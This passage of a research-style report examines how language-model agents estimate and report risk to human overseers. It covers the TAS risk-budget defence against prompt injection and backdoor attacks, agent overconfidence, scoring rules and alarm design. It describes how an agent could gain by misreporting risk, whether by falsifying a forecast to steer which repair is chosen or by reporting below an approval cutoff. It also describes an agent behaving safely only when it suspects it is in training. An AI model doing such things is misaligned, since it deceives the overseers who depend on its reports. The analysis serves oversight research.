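In the vehicle example, the best estimate is that the vehicle is 2 metres to the right of the centre. With a variance of 0.8 and γ = 0.25, it should act as if it were 2.5 metres off and move 1.25 metres to the left, rather than the 1 metre it would move with no uncertainty. With a variance of 2 or more, the entropic risk is infinite whatever the vehicle does. Passing on only the mean is therefore no longer enough, because the best action also depends on the variance. Passing 2.5 metres to another program as a position estimate would be wrong, since the best estimate is still 2 metres.

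For other measures of harm, the full joint distribution can take a lot of memory. Laschos and colleagues show that if U is a sum of exponentials, the agent can instead keep one weighted distribution over states for each exponential. With ten states and two exponentials, the agent stores 20 numbers, while a joint distribution over those states and 100 levels of past cost would need 1,000.

### A shared risk budget for language-model agents

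*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to language-model agents. Its system, TAS, tracks the user's request, everything the agent has produced or observed, and the accumulated cost. The cost is a safety score that TAS calculates itself, so the running total is always available.

The agent starts with a budget of 20 for the whole task. When it proposes an action, TAS samples 200 possible outputs, scores each one and averages roughly the worst 5%, with slightly more weight on the higher scores. If this average is within the remaining budget, the agent takes the action and TAS subtracts the action's actual score from the budget. If not, TAS returns to the earlier state, rules out that action and has the agent choose another. After a few failed attempts, TAS ends the task with a safe standard reply.

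The researchers tested TAS with Llama3-70B, Qwen2-72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents. The table shows the attacks' average success rate across the four models.

| Attack | No defence | Best of the simpler defences | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the user's prompt | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Malicious instructions in the results of tools | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
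| Hidden triggers (backdoors) | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

When not under attack, the agents completed about as many tasks with TAS (63.6%) as without it (61.8%). On another benchmark, AgentDojo, TAS cut the rate of successful attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9%. TAS used 2.34 times as much computation as running the agent without a defence.

These are large improvements, although almost half of the attacks in the first row still worked. The newest model tested was GPT-5.2, so the figures may not hold for current models. It is also unclear how often TAS blocks harmless actions. Pan and colleagues list a false positive rate of 36.7% for TAS with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but this equals the share of tasks that the agent failed to complete, and the agent with no defence, which blocks nothing, has a rate of 43.3%.

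The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. When they replaced the tail average with an ordinary average, attacks through the user's prompt succeeded 78.9% of the time, about as often as with no defence. This supports looking at the tail, but an ordinary average is never higher than the average of the worst cases, so TAS's budget of 20 is much looser when applied to it. A smaller budget might have recovered some of the difference. It is also puzzling that removing the extra weight on the highest scores raised the attack success rate from 45.2% to 62.5%, since the largest weight was only about 5% above the smallest.

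The budget can also miss risk, because TAS subtracts the score a step actually gets, which can be far below the risk the step carried. Suppose every step has a 0.9% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 0. The average of the worst 5% is 18, which is within the budget of 20, so TAS allows the step, and the budget stays at 20 until a step scores 100. Over 100 such steps, the chance of at least one score of 100 is about 60%. Risk accumulates here as it does with separate cutoffs, and subtracting each step's estimated risk would prevent this.

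The scores come partly from hand-written rules. A tool with "delete" in its name counts as high risk and gets a base score of 6, which TAS multiplies by 2.2 if the action is irreversible, giving 13.2. By these rules alone, the agent could delete one folder per task but not two, whether the folders were stale copies or live data. A second language model also rates each action from its context and may notice the difference. But the 200 samples are possible outputs of the agent, so they come from its behaviour distribution. TAS doesn't require an estimate of the probability that the folder is live, and an overseer who saw only the remaining budget couldn't work it out.

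## Whether an agent's stated risks can be trusted

An overseer can ask the agent how likely a folder is to hold live data. A language model will almost always give a number, but the number may bear little relation to how often such folders turn out to hold live data. Passing on the 2% helped in the folder examples only because it was accurate.

### Where a probability can come from

Engineers can get a probability out of a language-model agent in four ways, and each measures something different.

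Token probabilities are the easiest to obtain for anyone who runs the model. They measure what the model is likely to write next, so they belong to the behaviour distribution. If a model gives 50% each to two differently worded commands that delete the same folder, its token probabilities suggest uncertainty even though either command would delete the folder.

An engineer can avoid the problem of wording by running the agent several times, grouping the answers that mean the same thing and measuring how far they agree. But this still describes behaviour, so an agent that makes the same mistake in every run will look certain.

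Stated confidence is a percentage that the model writes when a prompt asks for one. It can refer to any event, including whether a folder is live. But the model generates it like any other text, so it can be badly wrong.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as whether an answer will be right, from a model's internal activity. It may pick up information that the model doesn't use. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) cites work that uses probes to predict from a question alone whether the model will answer it correctly. Probes need access to the model's internals and labelled examples, and they can perform poorly, as did the decoder that Okcu and colleagues used to track an agent's position in a grid.

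Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, compared the first three sources. They gave five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, research questions from three collections and ran each model eight times on each question. The models could search the web and stated their confidence at every step. The researchers measured each signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

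At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Perplexity, a common summary of token probabilities, had AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and collection. The researchers also tested agreement between repeated samples on two of the models. It usually did somewhat worse than stated confidence, but one version of this measure scored higher for both models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

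### Confidence during long tasks

A high AUROC doesn't make a number usable as a probability. An agent that states 99% before every success and 98% before every failure has a perfect AUROC, but anyone who takes the 98% literally will be badly misled.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined both properties in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They gave coding agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files of real software. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the attempt, during it, or after reading the finished code. It could inspect files but couldn't run tests.

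| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were far too confident, and reading the finished code didn't help them tell good work from bad. With only 100 tasks, the apparent advantage of estimating beforehand could be due to chance.

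Asking the second agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. However, the new prompt lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount for good and bad code. A standard statistical correction, which fits a curve from stated probabilities to actual results, reduced GPT's error to 0.01 without the new prompt, but it can't add information. Because GPT's estimates barely separated successes from failures, the corrected ones would mostly lie near 35%, and an overseer still wouldn't know which code to check. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that agents' stated confidence needs recalibration before anyone reads it as a probability, although it can be used to rank cases.

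Estimates made partway through a task were no better. Confidence fell as the work went on in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, and it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. But when Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of easier coding tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Newer and more capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success, although Claude models' predictions improved with capability on single-step tasks.

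In the research tasks of Li and colleagues, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point, and none reached 0.70 even at 90%. The researchers attribute this to agents changing their approach. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web searching, agents changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Confidence in a line of search that the agent later drops has little to do with the final answer. Within five steps of the last change, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from below 0.15 to between 0.3 and 0.5.

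Li and colleagues' final AUROC of 0.85 is much higher than anything Kaddour and colleagues measured, perhaps because the tasks differ. A web page that fits every clue in a question is strong evidence that the answer is right, while code can look right and still fail. Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final confidence and restarting the run if it is low. This suits an agent that only reads web pages, but restarting can't restore a folder that an agent deleted halfway through. The overseer of such an agent needs a reliable estimate before the deletion, when these estimates are weakest.

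Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for stating confidence that matched the eventual result of a run. In a simulated household, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the success rate did not drop. The trained agent could often predict from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, and an overseer watching a single run needs to know which kind it is.

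In all these experiments, agents estimated the chance of completing a task. An agent can complete its task and destroy data along the way, so a well-calibrated 90% estimate of success is compatible with almost any risk of disaster.

### Good on average and wrong in the tail

Calibration error is an average, so it can be small even when estimates of tail risk are badly wrong. If every folder has a 2% chance of being live and the agent always states 0.01%, its calibration error is about 0.02, far lower than that of Hathidara's trained agent. But an overseer with L = 1,000 who trusts the 0.01% will delete every folder, expecting 0.90 from each when the true expected value is −19.02.

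The usual way of calculating the error also hides such mistakes. Hathidara sorts forecasts into ten groups of equal width, so forecasts of 0.01% and 9% fall into the same group. Narrower groups would separate them, but each would need enough cases to count the failures.

For rare events, that takes a great many cases. If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is below one in 10,000, a tester needs a run without failures that would have had at most a 5% chance if p were that high:

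0.9999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000.

If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 47,000. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks, and zero failures on them would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 3%.

The amount of testing an overseer needs therefore depends on her stakes. With L = 5, her cutoff for deleting is 3.3%, and 89 folders without live data are enough to put the average risk below it. With L = 1,000, the cutoff is 0.02%, and she needs about 15,000 such folders. If the agent gives such a low estimate for ten folders a day, collecting that many takes four years, and someone must check whether each folder held live data.

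The trials must also resemble later use. Thirty thousand trials on copies of one project reveal little about how the agent will behave on the next. The Alignment Research Center adds that an intelligent system might deliberately avoid harmful actions when it suspects that it is in training, which would make a clean record misleading no matter how many trials it covered.

Importance sampling needs far fewer trials to estimate an agent's rare outputs, but it does this by changing what the model writes, and changing the model doesn't affect which folders are live. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate rare behaviour from a network's internal structure, without waiting for examples. In its illustration, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each has a one in 100 chance of being active. The chance of all 20 is 10^−40 if they are independent and one in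 100 if they always occur together, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how the features are related. In the centre's experiments, these methods had not outperformed importance sampling.

### The lowest of ten estimates

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even when an agent's estimates are unbiased, the option it picks for having the best estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too favourable, and choosing the best estimate selects for both.

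The forum page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

Suppose an agent compares ten ways of clearing disk space. Each has a true 2% chance of destroying live data, and the agent's estimates of that chance have independent errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 0.5%. The agent picks the action with the lowest estimate and reports that estimate, although the true risk is still 2%.

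The error can change the decision. With L = 20, deleting is better than asking only if the risk is below 0.95%. A single estimate would fall below that cutoff about 15% of the time, but the lowest of ten does so about 80% of the time. An overseer would then usually approve a deletion worth 0.58 when asking is worth 0.80. Searching through more options makes the reported risk even less accurate.

The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because the best option is then chosen more often. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper changed some of its figures but confirmed this pattern.

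Their remedy is Bayesian. The agent should combine each estimate with what it knew about such actions beforehand, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Suppose true risks vary around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the errors still have a standard deviation of 1 point. The corrected estimate is

2% + [0.5² / (0.5² + 1²)] × (estimate − 2%),

so it keeps only a fifth of the distance from 2%. The lowest of ten raw estimates now averages about 0.3%, and the correction raises it to about 1.7%, which is also the average true risk of the chosen action. This works only if the agent knows roughly how much the risks vary and how large its errors are.

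A simpler check is to have a separate program estimate the risk of the chosen action. If its errors are independent of the first estimate, they did not influence the choice. But if the agent keeps proposing actions until one passes the check, it will favor actions whose risk the second program underestimates.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

A forecaster that makes errors of this kind still reports what it believes. A forecaster might instead do better by misreporting its beliefs, depending on how the overseer or developer rewards forecasts.

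A scoring rule S(p, ω) gives a score to a forecast p when the outcome ω occurs. If the forecaster believes the probabilities are q, the expected score of reporting p is

S(p; q) = Σ q(ω) · S(p, ω), summed over all outcomes ω.

The rule is proper if reporting p = q always gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that paying every forecaster $5 is proper but gives them no reason to be accurate.

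The Brier score is strictly proper. For a yes/no event it can take the form 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when p = q.

A small change to the formula can reward an agent for reporting more certainty than it has. Suppose the score is 1 − |p − y|, where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent believes the probability is q, its expected score is 1 − q − p(1 − 2q), which is highest at p = 0 whenever q is below 50%. An agent that puts the chance of live data at 2% and one that puts it at 49% would therefore both maximize their expected score by reporting 0%.

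Strictly proper rules also differ in how much they penalise mistakes in the tail. The Brier score is a squared error, so it penalises a report of 0.01% instead of 2% about as much as one of 50% instead of 52%. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Its expected penalty is 0.086 for the first mistake and 0.0008 for the second, so a developer who cares about rare disasters has a reason to prefer it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that all proper rules reward a forecaster for honestly reporting what it knows, but some give it more reason to gather further evidence first.

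### When the forecast decides what happens

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecast doesn't affect which outcome the scorer sees. That assumption fails when an overseer uses an agent's forecasts to choose an action.

Suppose a server has crashed and the overseer must choose between two repairs. The agent puts the chance of losing the data at 40% for repair A and 90% for repair B. The overseer will take the repair with the lower reported risk and grade the agent's forecast for that repair with a Brier score, scaled so that higher is better. If the agent reports honestly, she takes A, and the expected score is 0.76. If it reports 95% for A and 90% for B, she takes B, and the expected score is 0.91. The agent gains because B's result is easier to predict, and nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false.

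Chen and colleagues credit this observation to Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who studied it in 2010, and give an example in which several forecasters take turns revising a shared forecast, each earning a score for any improvement. A company is using the forecast to choose between solar power, currently given a two-thirds chance of profit, and wind, given two-fifths. The last forecaster agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one-third. If the forecaster corrects only the solar forecast, the company will choose wind, and the forecaster will earn nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the forecaster also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company will choose solar, and the forecaster can expect to gain 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

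Honesty returns if every action has some chance of being the one the overseer takes. Chen and colleagues divide the score by that chance:

score = S(p_a, ω) / R(a),

where R(a) is the probability of taking action a and p_a is the forecast for it. In the repair example, the overseer could take the repair with the lower reported risk 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. She would multiply the score by 100 in the second case. The expected score is then the same as if she had tested both repairs, which is 1.67 for honest forecasts and 1.37 for the lie about A.

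This requires the overseer to sometimes take an action she believes is worse. For the folder with a 2% chance of live data and L = 1,000, deleting at random 1% of the time loses about 0.20 per folder on average, a quarter of the value of asking. Deleting 0.01% of the time loses only 0.002, but each of those rare deletions is then weighted 10,000 times in the agent's score, so its total depends mostly on luck. Chen and colleagues prove that several forecasters can't all have strict incentives for honesty without such randomising, and that it is almost always necessary even with one forecaster. No sensible overseer would try an action that might destroy the company just to keep the agent's forecast honest, and an agent that could predict her refusal would have no reason to forecast that action's risk accurately.

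Other methods avoid the random choice. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several, including scoring the forecast against a substitute outcome or one known before the decision. A trial deletion in an isolated copy of the project could provide such an outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses two or more agents whose scores always add up to zero. If their forecasts differ on any action, the overseer takes such an action, so a false forecast can be tested when another agent contradicts it. Otherwise, she takes the action that looks best. When all the agents are honest and agree, this is always the best action. But two copies of one model may share a mistake and honestly agree on a wrong forecast.

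### What a recommendation can reveal

An overseer could instead ask for a recommended action and a forecast of its result. Scoring only the forecast causes problems here too. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes a choice between a good action with many equally likely outcomes and a bad action with a certain outcome. An agent that is scored on its forecast with the Brier score does better by recommending the bad action, because it can predict the result perfectly.

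They prove that if a rule never gives the agent a reason to recommend a worse action, it can strictly reward the agent for accurately reporting only the recommended action's expected payoff, not the variance or the probability of a particular outcome. Every such rule amounts to giving or selling the agent shares in the overseer's project. Each share pays in proportion to the overseer's result, so the agent gains by recommending the best action. If the overseer offers shares at rising prices, the agent should buy until the price reaches what it expects a share to pay, which reveals the expected payoff.

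This is a serious limit for tail risk because an action with a 0.8% chance of losing 1,000 has the same expected loss as one almost certain to lose about 8. The agent would have no strict reason to report which one it was recommending. An overseer who knows the payoffs can still recover the probability if there are only two outcomes, but not if there is a third, such as a court order to keep the records.

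Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against letting any agent bet against a project when several agents are advising on it. An agent that profits when the project goes badly has a reason to recommend a harmful action.

### An agent with preferences of its own

Scoring rules work by attaching consequences to a report. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the receiver can't check it and sending it has no direct consequences for the sender. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models such messages when the sender and receiver want somewhat different things. The sender can then convey at most which of several intervals the truth lies in, even if the language allows an exact number.

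In a simple model, the safety of letting an agent work unsupervised is a number m between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent knows m. The overseer wants to grant freedom equal to m, the agent does best with m + 0.1, and each one's loss is the square of the difference between the freedom granted and its preferred amount. If the overseer believed exact reports, an agent whose true value is 0.5 would report 0.6. If she subtracted 0.1 from every report, it would report 0.7, so exact reports can't remain credible.

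Two messages can, with the division at 0.3. For the lower message, the overseer grants 0.15, the middle of its interval, and for the higher one 0.65. An agent at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages. Agents below 0.3 prefer the lower message and agents above 0.3 the higher one, so neither has a reason to lie. In general, n messages are possible only if

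2n(n − 1)b < 1,

where b is the sender's bias. With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so two is the maximum. A bias of 0.01 allows seven messages, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which conveys nothing.

The two messages work like a flag, but they result from a conflict of interest rather than a designer's choice. The intervals are also wider at the end the sender favours, so an agent that benefits from seeming safe sends the same message at 0.35 as at 0.99. The overseer therefore learns least about differences among the actions that look safest, where an unlikely disaster would be hardest to notice.

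In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) proposes that an overseer who knows the agent's preferences add a payment to compensate it for decisions it dislikes. The agent then gains nothing by steering the overseer's decisions.

### How far the theory fits trained systems

These models describe a forecaster who has settled beliefs and chooses the report with the highest expected score. A language model instead learns through training, which adjusts it step by step towards higher rewards and may stop well short of the best possible behaviour.

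In Hathidara's experiments with a simulated web shop, confidence trained with the Brier score had an AUROC of 0.864. With the absolute-error score, which should push every report to 0% or 100%, the AUROC was 0.839, and the difference could easily be chance. The method for turning rewards into updates mattered more. With the same reward, one method reached 0.80 and 0.88 in two runs, while another reached only 0.61 and 0.68. But AUROC measures only ranking, so these results can't show whether the absolute-error score made the probabilities themselves less accurate.

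The theory is still useful for checking what a reward encourages. Hathidara's agent receives one reward for succeeding and another for its Brier score. With equal weights, an agent that succeeds with probability p and reports it honestly has an expected reward of p + 1 − p(1 − p), or 1 + p². This rises with p, so the agent can't gain by failing on purpose, even though certain failure is easy to predict. If the Brier score counted more than success, an agent with a low chance of succeeding could gain by failing on purpose.

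One version of the reward also adds a small bonus, 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), to keep the stated confidence c away from 0% and 100%. If the true chance of success is p, the agent maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2) / 1.4. An agent that is 98% sure of success does best by stating 84%, and no agent gains by stating more than about 86%. The bonus may help training, but it discourages agents from reporting small risks of failure as small.

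Models' current overconfidence looks more like error than strategy. When Kaddour and colleagues had models judge each other's code, GPT rated its own work 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's work higher, by 19 points. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models accepted or declined jobs roughly rationally given their stated chances of success, which suggests that these estimates are close to whatever guides their choices. But the estimates were too high, which made the decisions worse.

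Training could still create a conflict of interest unintentionally. Suppose a developer rewards an agent whenever an overseer approves its action, and she approves any action with a stated risk below 1%. If the agent puts the risk at 2%, reporting just under 1% worsens its expected Brier score by about 0.0001, so an approval bonus of 0.001 more than makes up for the false report. Records of past actions would only partly help correct this, because nobody observes what the blocked actions would have done.

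## Whether people decide better with probabilities or with flags

An accurate estimate helps only if the person receiving it uses it well. An ideal overseer can never do worse with the agent's 2% estimate than with the bare word "delete", but a real one may misread the number, skip it, or approve every request to get on with her work. Psychologists have studied these problems for decades with alarms and weather forecasts, and researchers have more recently run similar experiments with language models and agents.

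### Six messages about one folder

The agent could send any of the messages below about the folder with a 2% chance of containing live data. L is again the loss from deleting live data.

| Message | What the overseer can decide from it | When it misleads her |
|---|---|---|
| The action: "delete" | Whether to follow an agent that has her stakes and options | When her loss is larger than the agent assumed |
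| A flag with a stated cutoff: "no flag, so the chance of live data is below 5%" | Whether to delete, if her L is at most 3 | When her L is higher and she takes silence for safety |
| The probability of a named harm: "2% chance of live data" | Whether to delete at any L, and how to add evidence of her own | When the estimate is wrong, or the real danger is a harm that nobody named |
| A prediction set: "stale or live, with 99% certainty" | Which action has the best payoff she can count on in 99% of cases | When she reads the two states as equally likely, or when a 95% set leaves out "live" |
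| A tail figure: "99% CVaR of 5" | Whether she could bear the average loss in the worst 1% of cases | When the agent assumed the wrong L (and the figure is the same for any chance from 1% to 100%) |
| A request: "2% chance of live data. Delete, ask the owner or move to storage?" | Which option suits her stakes, and whether to add another | When the list omits the best option, or she picks the top one by habit |

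Stating the cutoff takes almost no effort and makes a flag more useful. If the agent says it flags any chance of 5% or more, then no flag means the chance is below 5%, which is low enough for anyone whose L is 3 or less to delete. If the agent doesn't state the cutoff, the chance could be almost anything when there is no flag.

How people respond to warnings depends heavily on how often the warnings turn out to be real. Results about ideal deciders, such as the proof by Kiyani and colleagues that a prediction set is enough for some of them, don't settle how people will respond.

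### How many flags are real

Suppose one deletion in 1,000 would destroy live data, and a detector flags 95% of those deletions and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 deletions, 100 would destroy live data. The detector would flag 95 of them, along with 4,995 harmless ones.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live data | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Stale copy | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

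Only 95 of the 5,090 flags (1.9%) mark real dangers. An overseer who investigates them all will look at about 54 flags for each real danger.

The detector is still useful to an overseer with L = 1,000. Her cutoff is 0.02%, so without a detector she should ask about every folder, for an average payoff of 0.80. A folder without a flag has about a 0.005% chance of containing live data, which is below her cutoff, so she can delete the folder. If she deletes the unflagged folders and asks about the rest, her average payoff rises to 0.94. Nearly all of the gain comes from the 95% of folders that she no longer has to ask about.

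An overseer with L = 5 gains nothing from the flag. Her cutoff is 3.3%, so she should delete a folder even when the detector flags it. With these error rates, the flag changes the right decision only for values of L between about 10 and 3,800.

For half the flags to be real, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 5% to about 0.1% without missing any more dangers. Raising the cutoff alone can't do that, because a higher cutoff also misses more dangers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates this tradeoff for warnings based on a language model's own confidence. It reports that confidence signals typically have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. In its simulation, with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong has to discard 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. An error rate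 of 5% would still be far too high for rare disasters.

People notice when most alarms are false and respond less, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In a 2014 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 8% of participants responded to almost every alarm when half the alarms were real, and 90% did when nine in ten were real. Far fewer than half of the alarms from the detector above are real.

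### Alarms with more than two levels

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm as a remedy. It uses two or more cutoffs to separate probable dangers from possible ones. Suppose a second cutoff divides the 5,090 flags into 200 alarms, of which 80 are real, and 4,890 warnings, of which 15 are real. An alarm then has a 40% chance of involving live data, and a warning has a 0.3% chance. The same detector can now serve both overseers, which was not possible with a single cutoff. The overseer with L = 5 should ask about the alarms and ignore the warnings, while the one with L = 1,000 should ask about both.

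The 1988 experiment found a benefit only when participants had a heavy workload, and Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that it had just four participants. They tested 60 people, who ordered supplies for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system checked containers for faults. Half the participants had a yes/no alarm. The others got the same alerts, divided into 52 warnings and 16 alarms per 100 containers, and 14 of the 16 alarms signaled real faults.

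When participants could not check an alert, they acted on about two-thirds of the yes/no alarms. With the graded system, they acted on 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. When they could open the raw data behind an alert, both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but the yes/no group checked 92% of its alarms, while the graded group checked only 37% of its alarms. The graded group also had more time for the ordering task and did better at it.

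More levels may help further. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, reports fewer wrong decisions with four levels than with three, and fewer with three than with a yes/no alarm.

A later experiment at the same university complicates this. It compared graded systems with two yes/no alarms, one with a low cutoff (43% of its alarms were real) and one with a higher cutoff (69%). The alarm with the higher cutoff did best. That alarm itself missed more faults than the other systems, but its users missed the fewest, apparently because they acted on every alarm. Most people who had four levels treated them as roughly two. Ten of 14 ignored nearly all the lowest warnings, and half treated the higher warnings as full alarms.

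This is good evidence for flags that people can believe, but it comes from a setting where 30% of containers were faulty and a missed fault meant losing 2 points. If a missed folder means losing 1,000, the harm from dangers that a stricter alarm misses could easily outweigh the benefit of people responding better to the ones it detects.

### Road salt and the chance of frost

Weather forecasting is a closer comparison to the folder, because forecasters can give the public a single temperature, a recommendation or a probability. Joslyn and LeClerc argued for probabilities in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012). LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) describes three experiments of this kind in detail.

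In these experiments, students managed a road maintenance company over 120 winter days. Each day they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. They earned real money for good results. Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and some groups also saw the chance of freezing or a recommendation that applied the 17% rule correctly. The table covers the 150 students in the first experiment who began with the more accurate forecasts.

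| Forecast | Average loss per decision compared with the best policy | Failure to salt when the chance was 17–23% |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 51% |
| With a recommendation | $293 | 51% |
| With a chance, such as "20%" | $223 | 65% |
| With a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this" | $205 | 54% |

The students who saw probabilities made clearly better decisions overall. The recommendation made no significant difference, although following it every time would have matched the best policy. In a second experiment with 169 students, LeClerc explained the rule behind the recommendation or its long-run benefits. Neither explanation improved the average value of decisions, though students given the recommendation without an explanation made somewhat fewer errors near the cutoff than students given no recommendation (35% against 41%).

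The last column of the table matters more for tail risk. When the chance of freezing was just high enough to justify salting, students who saw the probability took less precaution than the others. Many seem to have thought 20% was too low to act on. Those who described a cutoff put it at around 27% to 31% on average, and only two of 155 said they had compared the cost of salt with the penalty. An overseer with L = 1,000 could make the same mistake with a 2% chance of live data, which sounds small but is 100 times her cutoff.

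A third experiment, with 178 students, combined the recommendation with the probability. The expected cost per decision was $1,034 when the probability was given as a percentage and $1,054 when it was given as a frequency, compared with $1,121 when students saw only the temperature. LeClerc sees this as strong support for the combination. The two did work well together, but no group saw only the probability, so the recommendation's own contribution is unclear. Students who saw both still failed to salt in 51% to 60% of the cases just above the cutoff.

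Probabilities made no significant difference for the 134 students in the first experiment who began with the less accurate forecasts. These students also trusted the better forecasts less once those arrived, so an early run of poor estimates from an agent may reduce the benefit of reporting good ones later.

### How people read a language model's confidence

People are poor at telling a language model's right answers from its wrong ones from its text alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that answers from three models were right. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. The models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained information that was missing from the text.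 Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

The researchers then had the models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and selected the cases where the wording matched the model's actual confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions did not, probably because few of them knew enough to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. An overseer who learns that a deletion is risky is in a better position because she can ask the owner.

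Confidence labels had very little effect in a much larger experiment. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer each about gardening, physics or medicine. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 on a five-point scale, and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. The gap was about a sixth of a standard deviation and was no larger for medical questions. People trusted answers marked with percentages (85% or 30%) less than those marked "high" or "low", by a similarly small margin.

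Part of the trouble may be that people disagree about what the number refers to. Warren and colleagues held eight interviews before their study. Some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. "2% chance that this folder holds live data" leaves less room for confusion than "98% confident" because it names the event. The study's participants were also rating a screenshot, with nothing to gain or lose, whereas LeClerc's students saw the results of their decisions 120 times.

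More detailed marking can do harm. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. Marking uncertainty on relations led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because the marks felt like a check.

### Approving requests by habit

Many agents ask permission for each command instead of sending a probability or a flag, and people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and three said they read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or inadequate user review had contributed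 to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

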